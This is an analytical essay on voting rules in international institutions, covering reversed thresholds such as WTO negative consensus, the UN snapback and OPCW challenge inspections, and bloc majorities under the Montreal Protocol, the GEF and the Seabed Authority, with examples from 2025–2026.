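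Legal scholars disputed the choice of article. *From Security to Economics* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) argues that the freeze remains mainly a foreign policy measure, so the Council used a power that the treaty does not give it. The regulation's economic case is weaker than its security case. Almost any foreign policy decision has some economic effect, and if that were enough, the majority could get round most vetoes. But the Council had already used the article for energy and defence lending, and a freeze does not take the money away from its owner. The Parliament is challenging the defence lending scheme in court, although it supports the scheme.

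### What followed in 2026

A week after the vote, EU leaders decided against using the frozen assets to fund Ukraine directly and agreed on a €90 billion loan backed by the EU budget. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz had suggested that Article 122 could also be used for a loan based on the assets. Kreilinger had warned that states angry about the workaround might use the vetoes they still had. In early 2026 Orbán, who lost power that April, did block the €90 billion loan, but Mediafax's *Adio, Veto! România și alte 10 state vor o revoluție* links this to a dispute with Ukraine over the Druzhba oil pipeline, so he may not have been retaliating for the December vote.

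The Russian central bank sued on 27 February, asking the EU's General Court to annul the regulation. According to Kyiv Post's *Bank of Russia Challenges EU Sovereign Asset Freeze in EU Court*, the bank argues that the regulation violates its property rights, its access to justice and the immunity of states, and that the Council needed unanimity. The Russian legal news agency RAPSI reports that this last argument relies on Article 215 of the treaty, which covers economic sanctions. Under that article, the Council acts by qualified majority, but only after a foreign policy decision, which normally has to be unanimous.

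By 6 October the Court had let twelve member states, the Commission and the High Representative join the case on the Council's side, over the bank's objections. The twelve include Germany, France, Spain and Poland, but not Hungary, Slovakia or any of the four governments that had attached the statement to the minutes.

Two Hungarian cases concern the boundary between majority and unanimity. In the first, Orbán's government challenged the use of revenue from frozen Russian assets to arm Ukraine. The other members had excluded Hungary from that vote because it was not contributing to the fund, according to Hromadske's *EU court dismisses Hungary's challenge to Russian asset proceeds for Ukraine*. On 9 September 2026 the General Court dismissed the case without ruling on whether the exclusion was lawful. It had no jurisdiction over a decision so closely tied to foreign policy choices, as the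 Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-457/24* (2026) explains. In the second, Hungary asks the Court of Justice to annul the EU's ban on Russian energy imports, arguing that such a ban is a sanction and needs unanimity, according to IENE's *Hungary Challenges EU Ban on Russian Gas at European Court of Justice* (2026).

These disputes arise because the EU has different voting thresholds for different subjects, and a measure can fall under more than one. When it is unclear which threshold applies, the OPCW normally uses the higher one. In the EU, the Commission proposes a legal basis, the majority can adopt it, and the courts may review the choice years later. The OPCW's method protects the minority better, but the EU's method allowed the EU to act before the freeze could lapse.

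### The debate about ending vetoes in foreign policy

In September 2026 eleven governments wrote to Kaja Kallas, the High Representative, asking her to explore more majority voting in foreign policy. Euronews' *11 EU countries demand end to 'obstructive' vetoes on foreign policy* (2026) lists them as Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Romania, Spain and Sweden. They would still seek consensus, but they say it must encourage common action, "otherwise we will have legitimacy but no strength", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes*. The eleven have 62% of the EU's population, so they could not pass a measure alone even under qualified majority voting.

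Most of the letter's suggestions need no new voting rule. One is that governments should not link a foreign policy decision to an unrelated quarrel, as Orbán did with the pipeline. Another is that they should make more use of constructive abstention, which lets a state stay out of a decision without stopping the others. Under the treaty, the abstaining state need not apply the decision but must accept that the decision commits the EU. If the states abstaining in this way make up at least a third of the members and a third of the population, the decision fails.

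The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reported that the letter also asks governments to give justified, vital reasons before they block a move to majority voting. This recalls the Luxembourg Compromise. The EU's treaty already contains a version of that compromise for the few foreign policy decisions that a qualified majority can take. A member can stop the vote by declaring "vital and stated reasons of national policy". Having to state reasons may embarrass a government that has none, but nobody can overrule it if it insists.

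Small states have the most to lose from a change. Mediafax reports that they regard the veto as a last defence against the influence of larger members, and that none of the three Baltic states signed the letter. Their position is understandable, since Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania together have 1.4% of the EU's population. But vetoes also hurt the Baltic states, which have been among the strongest supporters of sanctions on Russia. At each renewal vote, a single government could have ended the sanctions, which the Baltic states consider vital to their security.

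On 6 October the Commission proposed majority voting on sanctions and on intermediate steps in membership talks, the news agency Interfax-Ukraine reported. For sanctions it would use the "passerelle", a treaty clause that lets governments move a subject from unanimity to qualified majority without amending the treaty. The clause does not cover decisions with military or defence implications. Using it requires unanimity, so any government can block the change. Petar Tanev, an expert on European politics, told The Insider that he therefore expected the political consequences of blocking a decision to change before the voting rule did.

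## Rules under which a decision stands unless enough members reject it

A reversed threshold lets a measure take effect unless enough members vote against it, so a high threshold restrains the measure's opponents instead of its supporters. If the threshold is a share of all members, abstentions help the measure instead of hurting it. The strictest version is negative consensus, under which a measure fails only if every member, including the one it favours, agrees to reject it. Drafters have used reversed thresholds for trade rulings, weapons inspections, sanctions, budget fines and, at the International Seabed Authority, plans for exploring the ocean floor.

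Applying such a rule to the fifteen-member board from the earlier calculations shows how far it shifts the errors. Suppose an accusation leads to sanctions unless enough members vote to reject it. As before, each member supports action with probability 0.8 if the violation is real and 0.3 if it is not, and otherwise votes to reject.

| Votes needed to reject | Wrongful action (innocent state, measure stands) | Wrongful inaction (real violation, measure rejected) |
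|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 28% | 0.01% |
| 12 | 70% | below 0.001% |
| 15 | 99.5% | below 0.001% |

If rejection takes eight votes, the result is the same as under a simple majority, because nobody abstains. If it takes ten, the board sanctions an innocent state 28% of the time, compared with 0.4% when ten members must vote in favour. If five members always back the accuser, the other ten must all vote to reject, and 97% of false charges go through. Such a rule therefore suits measures that do little harm when mistaken, such as an inspection that finds nothing. It can also work when someone other than the voters has already established the facts, as at the World Trade Organization (WTO).

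### From the GATT veto to negative consensus

Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that preceded the WTO, a government could complain that another had broken the trade rules, and a panel of experts would then write a report. But setting up a panel and adopting its report both required consensus, so the accused government could block either step. Governments often let rulings against them pass because they wanted others to do the same, but they could still block a ruling when a case mattered enough.

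Countries disputed the European Community's banana import rules under both systems. The Community favoured fruit from former colonies, and Latin American exporters won GATT rulings against it in 1993 and 1994, but it blocked the adoption of both. Guatemala, one of the winners, complained again under the WTO, together with Ecuador, Honduras, Mexico and the United States. This time the Community could not block the ruling, which members adopted in September 1997. In April 1999 they authorised the United States to withdraw trade concessions worth $191 million a year. The parties did not settle until 2009, so automatic adoption did not bring quick compliance.

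The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* has been in force since 1995. All members sit in the Dispute Settlement Body (DSB), which takes its decisions by consensus. Under the Understanding, four of these decisions pass unless the DSB rejects them by consensus.

| Decision | Article | What happens unless members agree by consensus to refuse |
|---|---|---|
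| Set up a panel | 6.1 | The panel exists at the latest from the second meeting at which the complainant asks for it |
| Adopt a panel report | 16.4 | The DSB adopts it within 60 days, unless a party appeals |
| Adopt an appeal report | 17.14 | The DSB adopts it within 30 days |
| Authorise retaliation | 22.6 | The DSB authorises it within 30 days of the deadline for compliance |

The government that won a WTO dispute can block rejection of the report by objecting alone. Members have not rejected a report since the WTO began.

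WTO members have left some dispute reports unadopted, but only because the parties wanted more time. In November 2026 China and Türkiye again asked to postpone adoption of a report on Turkish measures against Chinese electric vehicles, this time until 17 December. The parties to a case on India's technology tariffs have also postponed adoption repeatedly, as Kanth (2026) reports in *Brazil takes helm at DSB as US maintains Appellate Body blockage*. Extending the deadline takes an ordinary consensus. In one such case the United States agreed on the understanding that members would later consider the report under the "negative consensus decision rule", according to the US trade representative's office in *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026).

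An accused government can still block the first request for a panel. On 24 November 2026 Brazil requested a panel on US duties of 25% and 12.5%, and the United States objected, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). If Brazil repeats the request at the next meeting, the Dispute Settlement Body must set up the panel unless members reject it by consensus, which would require Brazil's agreement.

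Governments lost their vote on the merits of a case, but other checks replaced it. Citizens of the disputing countries may not sit on the panel unless both sides agree. Retaliation may not exceed the damage, and if the target disputes the amount, an arbitrator sets it. In the winter of 2025–26 the WTO's Dispute Settlement Body authorised the EU to retaliate against the United States over duties on Spanish olives, within limits an arbitrator had already set.

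### The judges who need everyone's consent

When governments gave up their veto over reports in 1995, they gained a right to appeal on points of law. The Appellate Body has seven seats, and three members hear each case. Members serve four-year terms, renewable once. Article 17.2 requires the DSB to fill vacancies "as they arise" but sets no deadline or default. Appointments therefore need ordinary consensus, and one objection leaves a seat empty.

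The United States used this gap to stop WTO members from filling seats on the Appellate Body, where terms ran out one after another from June 2017, according to *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body*, a paper by Japan's trade ministry (METI). On 11 December 2019 the Appellate Body fell below the three members it needs to decide an appeal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body*. The last member left about a year later. The Biden administration continued the Trump administration's refusal to let WTO members fill the seats.

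The empty seats also let a losing government stop the automatic adoption of a panel report. Under Article 16.4, an appeal suspends adoption until the appeal is complete, which cannot happen without judges. By appealing "into the void," a government can therefore block a ruling alone, much as it could under GATT.

Counts of these appeals differ. Wikipedia's *Appellate Body* cites a WTO figure of 32 by April 2025, of which the United States had filed two and faced 11. In September 2026 Jorge Castro, head of the WTO's legal affairs division, put the total at 25, including four in the past year, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). The lower figure probably leaves out appeals that were already pending when the Appellate Body stopped work, since the WTO had counted 25 disputes awaiting appeal by the end of 2022.

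On 30 January 2026 a panel ruled that the Inflation Reduction Act's tax credits for domestic content broke three WTO agreements, as Naidu (2026) recounts in *Into the Void*. The United States itself then appealed to the Appellate Body, which cannot function because Washington refuses to fill its vacancies. At the DSB meeting of 24 February, Washington blocked the appointments for the 95th time, according to Kanth (2026) in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*. Naidu sees a contradiction in members that most loudly demand new limits on other countries' subsidies but are unwilling to accept a ruling on their own.

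Other members also appeal rulings into the void. The EU (2026) complained in February that Indonesia had done this with a ruling on raw materials, "de facto blocking" a final result, although the EU had offered other ways to hear the appeal. But in another case between the two, Indonesia filed a "notice of other appeal", or cross-appeal, so the EU had presumably appealed first.

On 24 November 2026 Colombia proposed, for the 102nd time, to start filling the vacancies. It spoke for 132 of the WTO's 166 members, or nearly 80%, enough to meet a three-quarters threshold of the whole membership. WTO members can normally vote if they fail to reach consensus, though they almost never do. But a footnote to the WTO's founding agreement rules out voting in the DSB. The DSB therefore needs a consensus to appoint a judge, although it authorizes retaliation against a member unless there is a consensus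 to refuse.

### Interim arbitration and the position in 2026

The main substitute is the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, which a group of members set up in 2020. It relies on Article 25, which lets parties agree to arbitration and promise in advance to accept the award. The arbitrators notify the DSB of the award, but members do not vote on it and so cannot block it. The reversed rule for retaliation still applies if the losing party fails to comply.

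By March 2026, 61 members had joined and the arrangement had resolved two appeals, according to the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. The director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, argued that its success lies mainly in its members' promise not to appeal into the void against one another. This is a fair point, since a losing government has less reason to appeal when the appeal will be heard. However, the arrangement binds only its members. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* explains that an appeal can still go into the void if either party is an outsider, and the United States has not joined.

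Governments still find WTO panels useful despite the deadlock. The number of new complaints in 2025 was the highest since 2019, according to *2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019* (2026). Okonjo-Iweala counted 22 new disputes over two years, five panel reports adopted without appeal and eight disputes that the parties resolved themselves. These figures don't measure how many governments settled for less because the other side could have blocked a panel ruling by appealing to the non-functioning Appellate Body.

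Reform talks continue, and one information session, on 27 October 2026, dealt with ways to make panel reports final. Making them final would end appeals into the void without the need to appoint judges, because reports would again be adopted directly by negative consensus. It would also leave no way to correct an erroneous panel report. The United States told the November meeting that it could not accept the Appellate Body operating fully while reform talks continued.

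### The American complaint about overreach

Besides disliking the results, the United States accuses the Appellate Body of missing its deadline, letting former members finish cases, reviewing panels' findings of fact and giving opinions on questions the parties did not need answered. It also says the judges treated their own reports as precedent and created obligations that governments had never agreed to. At the DSB's October 2026 meeting, it listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

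Chatham House, a London research institute, grants that many of these concerns have some legitimacy and are widely shared. Under Article 17.5, an appeal may "in no case" take longer than 90 days, but appeals often did. Articles 3.2 and 19.2 forbid rulings to add to members' obligations, but once the DSB adopted every report automatically, governments had no practical way to enforce that limit. They could overrule the judges' reading of a treaty only by adopting an official interpretation, which requires the votes of three-quarters of all members, or 125 today. They have never adopted one, and any government that liked a ruling had reason to oppose an interpretation that would overrule it.

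The dispute over appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body is good evidence that automatic adoption removes a brake. Under GATT, a government that thought a panel had gone too far could block that one report and leave the rest of the system alone. Under the WTO, from 1995, it could not, and the closest decision that still needed its consent was the appointment of appeal judges. The United States blocked those appointments, which stopped every appeal, including those between countries that had no quarrel with the judges.

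Washington's objections are weaker evidence that the judges overreached because many of the rulings it objects to went against its own anti-dumping duties, and a government that loses often is likely to find the court too bold. Many of the 132 members that support new appointments have lost cases too. Some of them share the complaints but would still rather have the court than go without it.

### Challenge inspections, which nobody has requested

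The Chemical Weapons Convention allows any member to demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory. The Executive Council, which otherwise needs 28 of its 41 votes to act, can stop the inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Three-quarters of all its members, or 31, must vote to stop the inspection within 12 hours of the Council receiving the request, so it goes ahead if at least 11 do not. The member requesting the inspection and the member to be inspected may not take part in the decision.

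The accused state cannot refuse the inspection, but it can negotiate over access for up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country, and it may cover equipment unrelated to chemical weapons. Afterwards the Council considers whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection, and may make the accuser pay for it.

No member has used the procedure since the Convention came into force in 1997, and a lack of votes cannot be the reason. The 16 Council members that called on Russia to explain the poisoning of Alexei Navalny were too few to condemn it, but if one of them had demanded an inspection, the other 15 could have ensured that it went ahead by not voting against it. None of the 16 demanded one. The poison and its makers would probably have been gone before inspectors arrived, and a clean report would have helped Russia. The accuser might also have had to reveal intelligence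 sources, and could have expected a demand to inspect its own sites in return.

Defenders of the procedure think it deters cheating and makes governments more willing to answer questions privately. They may be right, but a threat that nobody has carried out in nearly thirty years becomes less credible, and an inspectorate that has only rehearsed such inspections may be slow when it has to conduct a real one.

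### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

The Security Council had lifted its sanctions on Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal, and resolution 2231 included a procedure, known as the snapback, for restoring them. Any party to the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, or they would return. A permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution, although a veto usually protects a state from sanctions.

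Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025 and offered to postpone the deadline if Iran let the inspectors back, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks. On 19 September only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the sanctions lifted. Nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. A Russian and Chinese draft for a six-month extension failed a week later by the same count. Each draft fell five votes short of the nine it needed, so no permanent member had to veto it. The sanctions returned on 28 September.

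The procedure depended on who had the right to start it. In August 2020 the United States, which had left the Iran nuclear deal two years earlier, tried to trigger the snapback of UN sanctions on the ground that resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members rejected its claim, and the Council proceeded as though it had received no notice. In 2025 nobody doubted that the three European governments were parties, but Iran, Russia and China argued that the Europeans had broken the deal and so had lost the right to invoke the snapback. Russia and China have refused to recognise the restored sanctions. A reversed threshold can put a measure into legal effect over a great power's objection, but enforcement still depends on governments that reject it.

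Resolution 2231 also left the judgement to the accuser, so the sanctions could return without any finding by the IAEA. In this case, the agency's Board of Governors had found Iran in non-compliance that June, which gave the accusation independent support.

An expiry date can have a similar effect. From 1998, WTO members repeatedly renewed a ban on customs duties on software, films and other electronic transmissions. Each renewal needed consensus. When members failed to agree in Yaoundé, Cameroon, the ban lapsed on 30 March 2026, the Mail & Guardian reports. By May, 60 members had agreed to keep such a ban among themselves. As with Iran, the members who wanted to preserve the existing arrangement had to secure enough support to do so.

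### Budget fines that the EU did not impose

The euro countries promise to keep their budget deficits below 3% of GDP. In November 2003 the Commission asked finance ministers to take the next step against France and Germany, which had both broken the limit. The proposal did not win a qualified majority, and the procedure stalled. After the debt crisis that began in Greece, the EU therefore reversed the voting rule. Since December 2011, a fine that the Commission recommends against a euro country takes effect unless the Council rejects it by a qualified majority within ten days. Only euro countries vote, and the country facing the fine is excluded.

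In July 2016 the Council found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to cut their deficits. The rules at the time called for a fine of up to 0.2% of GDP, or about €2.2 billion for Spain, but let the Commission recommend a smaller fine or none because of exceptional economic circumstances or after a reasoned request from the country. Both governments made such a request. On 27 July the Commission recommended no fine for either country, and the Council accepted this in August. A government that wanted a fine would have needed a qualified majority to change the recommendation.

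The new threshold could have kept a country's allies from blocking a proposed fine, but it had no effect when the Commission chose not to propose one. Leniency was perhaps wiser, since a fine would have enlarged the deficit it was meant to punish. However, the reform was supposed to take such political judgements away from ministers, and in practice it moved them to the commissioners. The EU has since reduced the fines and made them payable every six months, which may make them easier to impose.

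### Who starts the procedure, and when

A reversed threshold shifts power from the members who would vote on a measure to whoever can propose one. How often the rule is used then depends on what the proposer gains. The WTO's list of complaints reached number 646 with Brazil's in 2026. Governments that complain about tariffs hope to recover their own exporters' sales, and most countries accept litigation as a normal part of trade. But a government that demanded a chemical weapons inspection would face the diplomatic consequences alone, while every other member shared the benefit. Needing fewer votes would not change that.

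Drafters can give the task to an official, as the EU did with the Commission, but the official may have their own reasons to hold back. Drafters can also remove the choice, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with routine inspections, which take place because a plant makes certain chemicals, without anyone having to accuse it.

Deadlines also account for much of these rules' effect. The 12-hour limit leaves little time to organise 31 votes against an inspection. The three European governments could threaten to use the snapback only until 18 October 2025, when resolution 2231 was due to expire. The WTO's Article 17.2 has no such deadline. A clause that kept judges in office until members agreed on successors would have prevented the loss of the quorum, but it would also have kept in place the judges to whom the United States objected.

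When drafters let a decision stand unless enough members reject it, they need to give as much attention to the decisions it depends on. Members who cannot stop a measure directly will look for a way to block the appointments, money or staff it needs. Opponents of the OPCW's new investigators were outvoted in the Conference in June 2018, but they could still vote that autumn against the budget that paid for them.

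## Majorities required in each bloc of states

A bloc majority rule requires a majority within each of several named groups of states, such as developing and developed countries, usually on top of an overall threshold. The EU's double majority also sets two conditions, but it counts states and people without naming groups, so any mix of governments with enough of both can meet it. Drafters turn to bloc majorities when they expect states to divide the same way on every vote. Under a two-thirds rule, a quarter of the members would lose every vote in which all the others opposed them. To prevent this, they can ask for a much higher overall threshold or for a requirement that a majority of their own group agree.

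### The Montreal Protocol's consumption rule of 1987

The Montreal Protocol controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, starting with the chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators and spray cans. Its drafters expected the science to change, so they let meetings of the parties tighten the limits on a listed chemical through an "adjustment". An adjustment binds every party without fresh ratification, normally six months after the formal notice. The Protocol allows no reservations, so a government that opposes an adjustment must comply, break the treaty or withdraw. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

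Parties must first exhaust all efforts at consensus. The original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Official Journal of the European Communities, 1988) then allowed them to adopt an adjustment by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, if that majority accounted for at least half of the parties' total consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals. Industrial countries used more than four-fifths of the world's CFCs, and the United States and the European Community together used roughly half. Developing countries therefore could not pass an adjustment without industrial countries' support.

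The same text also used consumption in a rule that required a supermajority to stop a cut. CFC use was to fall to half its 1986 level from July 1998 unless two-thirds of the parties, representing two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. The weighting helped the ozone layer here, because a large consumer that wanted to stop the cut would have needed most other large consumers to agree. For adjustments, it had the perverse effect of shifting influence over the next decision from countries that cut their use quickly to those that delayed.

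### The London rule of 1990

China and India stayed out of the Protocol at first because they wanted money and technology before they gave up cheap refrigerants. In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to create a fund and dropped the consumption condition. Under UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)*, an adjustment still needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting, but these must now include a majority of the developing-country parties present and voting and a majority of the others. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

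Suppose 150 parties vote on making industrial countries give up a chemical five years early.

| Group | Voting | Yes | No | Yes votes needed | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All parties | 150 | 110 | 40 | 100 | Met |
| Developing countries | 110 | 95 | 15 | 56 | Met |
| Other countries | 40 | 15 | 25 | 21 | Not met |

The proposal fails despite winning 73% of the votes, because 25 industrial countries oppose it. If those 25 abstained, it would pass, because only yes and no votes count in each bloc and the other 15 votes in that bloc are in favour.

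The Protocol now has 197 voting parties, not counting the EU, which votes only in place of its members. By the usual count, 148 are developing countries and 49 are industrial. Two-thirds of 197 is 132, so without the bloc condition developing countries could by themselves set the industrial countries' deadlines and payments into the fund. A single threshold would have to be 173 votes, or 88%, to guarantee the support of a majority of industrial countries, and then any 25 parties could block a proposal. Under the London rule, 25 industrial countries can block a proposal, but it takes 66 developing countries to do so.

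The condition on the developing bloc has no effect when every country votes. Even if all 49 industrial countries vote yes, a proposal needs the votes of 83 developing countries, more than half of them, to reach 132. The condition matters only when the developing countries voting are fewer than twice as many as the industrial countries voting. That was possible in 1990, when many developing countries had not yet joined.

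### Bargaining without a vote

The parties adopted adjustments at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018, apparently always by consensus. Dawn's *Could voting break the plastics treaty deadlock?* reports that governments also prefer consensus under other environmental treaties that allow voting, and that their wish to avoid a vote pushes them "to find common ground".

Under the London rule, as in the EU Council, a government that objects alone can expect only a small concession, but one that speaks for most of its bloc can hold out for much more. The important bargains are therefore between the blocs, which usually trade earlier deadlines for money. In 2007 both blocs agreed to stop using HCFCs, the chemicals that had replaced many CFCs, ten years earlier than planned, and the parties agreed to fund the developing countries' extra costs.

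Being able to vote does not always speed up a decision. From 2009 several governments proposed adding HFCs, refrigerants that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate, to the Montreal Protocol. India, China and some Gulf states resisted, and formal negotiations began only after a deal in 2015. Supporters could perhaps have won a vote, but adding HFCs required an amendment, which would not have bound the outvoted states.

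Dawn contrasts these treaties, which cover dangerous chemicals, biodiversity and the high seas, with the UN climate convention. Governments have left the convention's voting rules unsettled since 1991, and Dawn reports that many people blame this for slow action on climate change. The success of the ozone treaty, which also allows voting, is weak evidence for that view because a few dozen companies made most CFCs and could sell the substitutes, whereas cutting greenhouse gases affects almost every industry.

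### Equal seats in the Multilateral Fund

The Multilateral Fund, which governments agreed on in London, pays the extra costs that developing countries incur in giving up the controlled chemicals. Industrial countries contribute according to the UN scale of assessments. Under UNEP's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee*, the committee that runs the Fund has seven members from each bloc. Each bloc chooses its own members, and the chair alternates between the blocs every year. The committee seeks consensus first. If that fails, it can decide by two-thirds of those present and voting, with a majority in each bloc. *The Multilateral Ozone Fund*, a 1999 article, calls these equal voting powers "an almost revolutionary precedent" between rich and poor countries, since development banks usually give more votes to those who pay more.

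If all fourteen members vote, a proposal needs ten votes, including at least four from each bloc. Because each bloc has seven seats, any ten votes already include at least three from each. Of the 16,384 possible combinations of yes and no votes, 1,471 (9.0%) reach ten. The bloc condition defeats only 70 of these, which lowers Coleman's measure of the power to act to 8.6%. But in those 70, one bloc is united and most of the other opposes it, which is probably the most likely way for this committee to split.

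According to *The Multilateral Fund*, an undated slide presentation, the committee has always decided by consensus. The voting rule may still explain why neither side tries to push its own budget through, since each knows it would fail. UNEP's *Executive Committee* says the rule is meant to keep either donors or recipients from dominating. However, deadlock favours the donors, because money stays in the Fund when the committee cannot agree on a project, and no voting rule can make a government pay its contribution on time.

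Under the London Amendment, a developing country that cannot meet its obligations because promised money or technology has not arrived may notify the secretariat. The other parties then cannot start non-compliance proceedings against it until their next meeting, where they can extend the pause. An extension requires the same majority in each bloc, so the donor countries can block it.

### The Global Environment Facility's two counts

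The Global Environment Facility (GEF) makes grants to developing countries for work on climate, biodiversity and other environmental problems. It began as a pilot programme at the World Bank, and its participants agreed in April 1992 to restructure it, according to its *Instrument for the Establishment of the Restructured Global Environment Facility*. Donors preferred to weight votes by money, as the World Bank does, while developing countries wanted one vote per state, as in the UN.

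Under the 1994 compromise, if the Council of the Global Environment Facility (GEF) cannot reach consensus, a decision needs votes representing 60% of the participating countries and 60% of total contributions. Countries that have paid in just over 40% of the money can therefore block a decision, and so can just over 40% of the participants, whatever they have paid. The GEF Instrument does not divide countries into donor and recipient blocs for this vote, so the rule is of the same type as the EU's double majority. In practice it gives rich and developing countries each a veto, much as the Montreal rule does, because a few rich countries contribute most of the money and most participants are developing countries.

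Changing the arrangement is harder than making decisions under it. Under the draft decision in GEF's *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023), the Assembly of all participants would approve changes by consensus.

### The Seabed Authority's chambers

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor outside national waters. Its Council has 36 members, and a 1994 agreement divides most of them into four chambers according to their interest in the minerals. Three chambers have four seats each, one for large consumers or importers, one for the biggest investors in seabed mining, and one for exporters that mine the same metals on land. The developing countries in the remaining seats form the fourth chamber.

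The Council normally decides questions of substance by two-thirds of the members present and voting, provided that no chamber has a majority against the decision. In a chamber of four, three no votes are enough to stop one that the other 33 members support.

The agreement makes a mining or exploration plan harder to reject than to approve once the Legal and Technical Commission, a body of experts, has recommended approval. *Towards the Abyss* explains that the plan then stands unless two-thirds of the Council members present and voting, including a majority in each of the four chambers, vote to reject it. The plan is also approved if the Council does not decide within the time limit, normally 60 days. Two members of the investors' chamber can therefore save a plan that the other 34 members want to reject, but only if they vote against rejection rather than abstain.

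Pew Charitable Trusts (2023) objected that this could force the Council to approve mining that the "vast majority" of its members oppose, even before the Authority has any regulations for it. This could happen because a clause obliges the Council to consider an application and approve it provisionally if the regulations are not ready within two years of a member's request. IISD, a Canadian research institute, reports that Nauru made such a request in June 2021. The deadline passed in 2023 without regulations.

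Pew discusses a solution in which the Council would instruct the commission to report on such an application without recommending approval or disapproval. This would reverse the default outcome, because the ordinary rule would then apply. Approval would need two-thirds of the votes, and any chamber could block it. A company might well contest the instruction, since the agreement tasks the commission with making recommendations.

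### The Authority's position in 2026

In December 2026 the International Seabed Authority still had no regulations for commercial mining. The Council must adopt them by consensus, so one member can hold them up, whereas refusing a mining plan takes two-thirds of the votes, including a majority in each of the four chambers. The Council met from 13 to 24 July, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 24 July 2026* (2026) describes the difficulty of reaching consensus on the last day. Delegates made progress on test mining, regional environmental plans and rules against monopolies, according to IISD's *Complexity and controversy dominate talks on deep seabed exploitation rules*. The Council also extended a disputed exploration contract, according to the headline of Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*.

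The dispute probably concerned one of two subsidiaries of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. The commission had flagged both for "possible non-compliance" with their contracts, and they complained that nobody had told them why. On 18 July the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea unanimously ordered the Authority to give them the information they had asked for, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026). No party had brought such a case before. The companies gained protection against a possibly wrongful finding without any state's vote.

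Nobody has tested the reversed threshold on a commercial mining plan, because no company has submitted one to the Authority. Companies have instead applied to the United States, which never joined the Authority and regards seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas. Alberts and Alegría, in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, calculate that in one part of the Pacific, the areas companies have applied for or received under American law cover about half as much seabed as the Authority has designated for mining. Some of these claims overlap with the Authority's contracts. Alberts and Alegría also count 46 countries that want to slow the industry. Reuters' *TMC Appoints Exxon Veteran Liam Mallon to Board* reports that the Trump administration has signalled it is close to approving permits.

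The drafters of the 1994 agreement had tried to prevent this. They reserved a seat in the consumers' chamber for the state that had the largest economy when the Law of the Sea Convention entered into force. That state was the United States, which could take the seat if it wished and, with two allies in the chamber, block ordinary decisions. Despite this offer, the Senate has never approved ratification of the Convention. The chambers now protect mining interests within the agency, but the most determined miners can bypass it.

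### Who belongs to which bloc

Requiring a majority in each bloc means having a rule for sorting states into blocs, and the Montreal Protocol's rule has become outdated. Its developing bloc consists of developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the originally controlled chemicals per person a year, either when they joined or at some point before 1999. These countries also got ten more years to comply. The per-person limit was a poor measure of the size of the problem. With about 1.1 billion people in 1990, China could have used some 340,000 tonnes a year without exceeding it, roughly a third of what the whole world used in 1986.

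The test does not move a country out of the developing bloc when it becomes rich, and South Korea and Singapore are still in it. Changing blocs has usually required a request from the country and a decision by the parties. South Africa moved into the developing bloc in 1997, and Romania asked to leave it after joining the EU. A country that would lose money from the Fund or a later deadline has little reason to ask to leave. When the parties agreed on HFCs in 2016, they kept the bloc but gave ten of its members, including India and Saudi Arabia, a later timetable than the rest.

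The Seabed Authority's chambers can change more easily because members elect the Council for four-year terms and the criteria refer to current trade and investment. The International Seabed Authority (2026) had the election for 2027 to 2030 on its agenda in July. A state may qualify for more than one chamber, though, so members can bargain over which one it joins. The GEF's rule doesn't require reclassifying countries, because a country's share of the contributions rises as it pays in more.

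Votes are also hard to count by bloc when one representative speaks for states on both sides. A paper from the G24, a group of developing countries, proposed a trial of double majorities at the World Bank, where eight of the 24 seats on the Executive Board then represented both richer and borrowing countries. It suggested that the holders of those eight seats each cast two votes, one for each side.

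### Whether two blocs mean two vetoes

Requiring a majority in each bloc lets half of any bloc's members block a decision, so the rule's effect depends on how many states each bloc contains and how closely they work together.

| Decision | Smallest group that can block it if everyone votes |
|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | 25 of the 49 industrial countries |
| Multilateral Fund project | 4 of the 7 members from either bloc |
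| GEF grant | Donors with just over 40% of contributions |
| Ordinary Seabed Council decision | 3 members of a four-seat chamber |
| Rejection of a recommended mining plan | 2 members of a four-seat chamber |

In a bloc of two, such as one made up of the United States and China, the main home countries of frontier AI developers, each member would have a veto.

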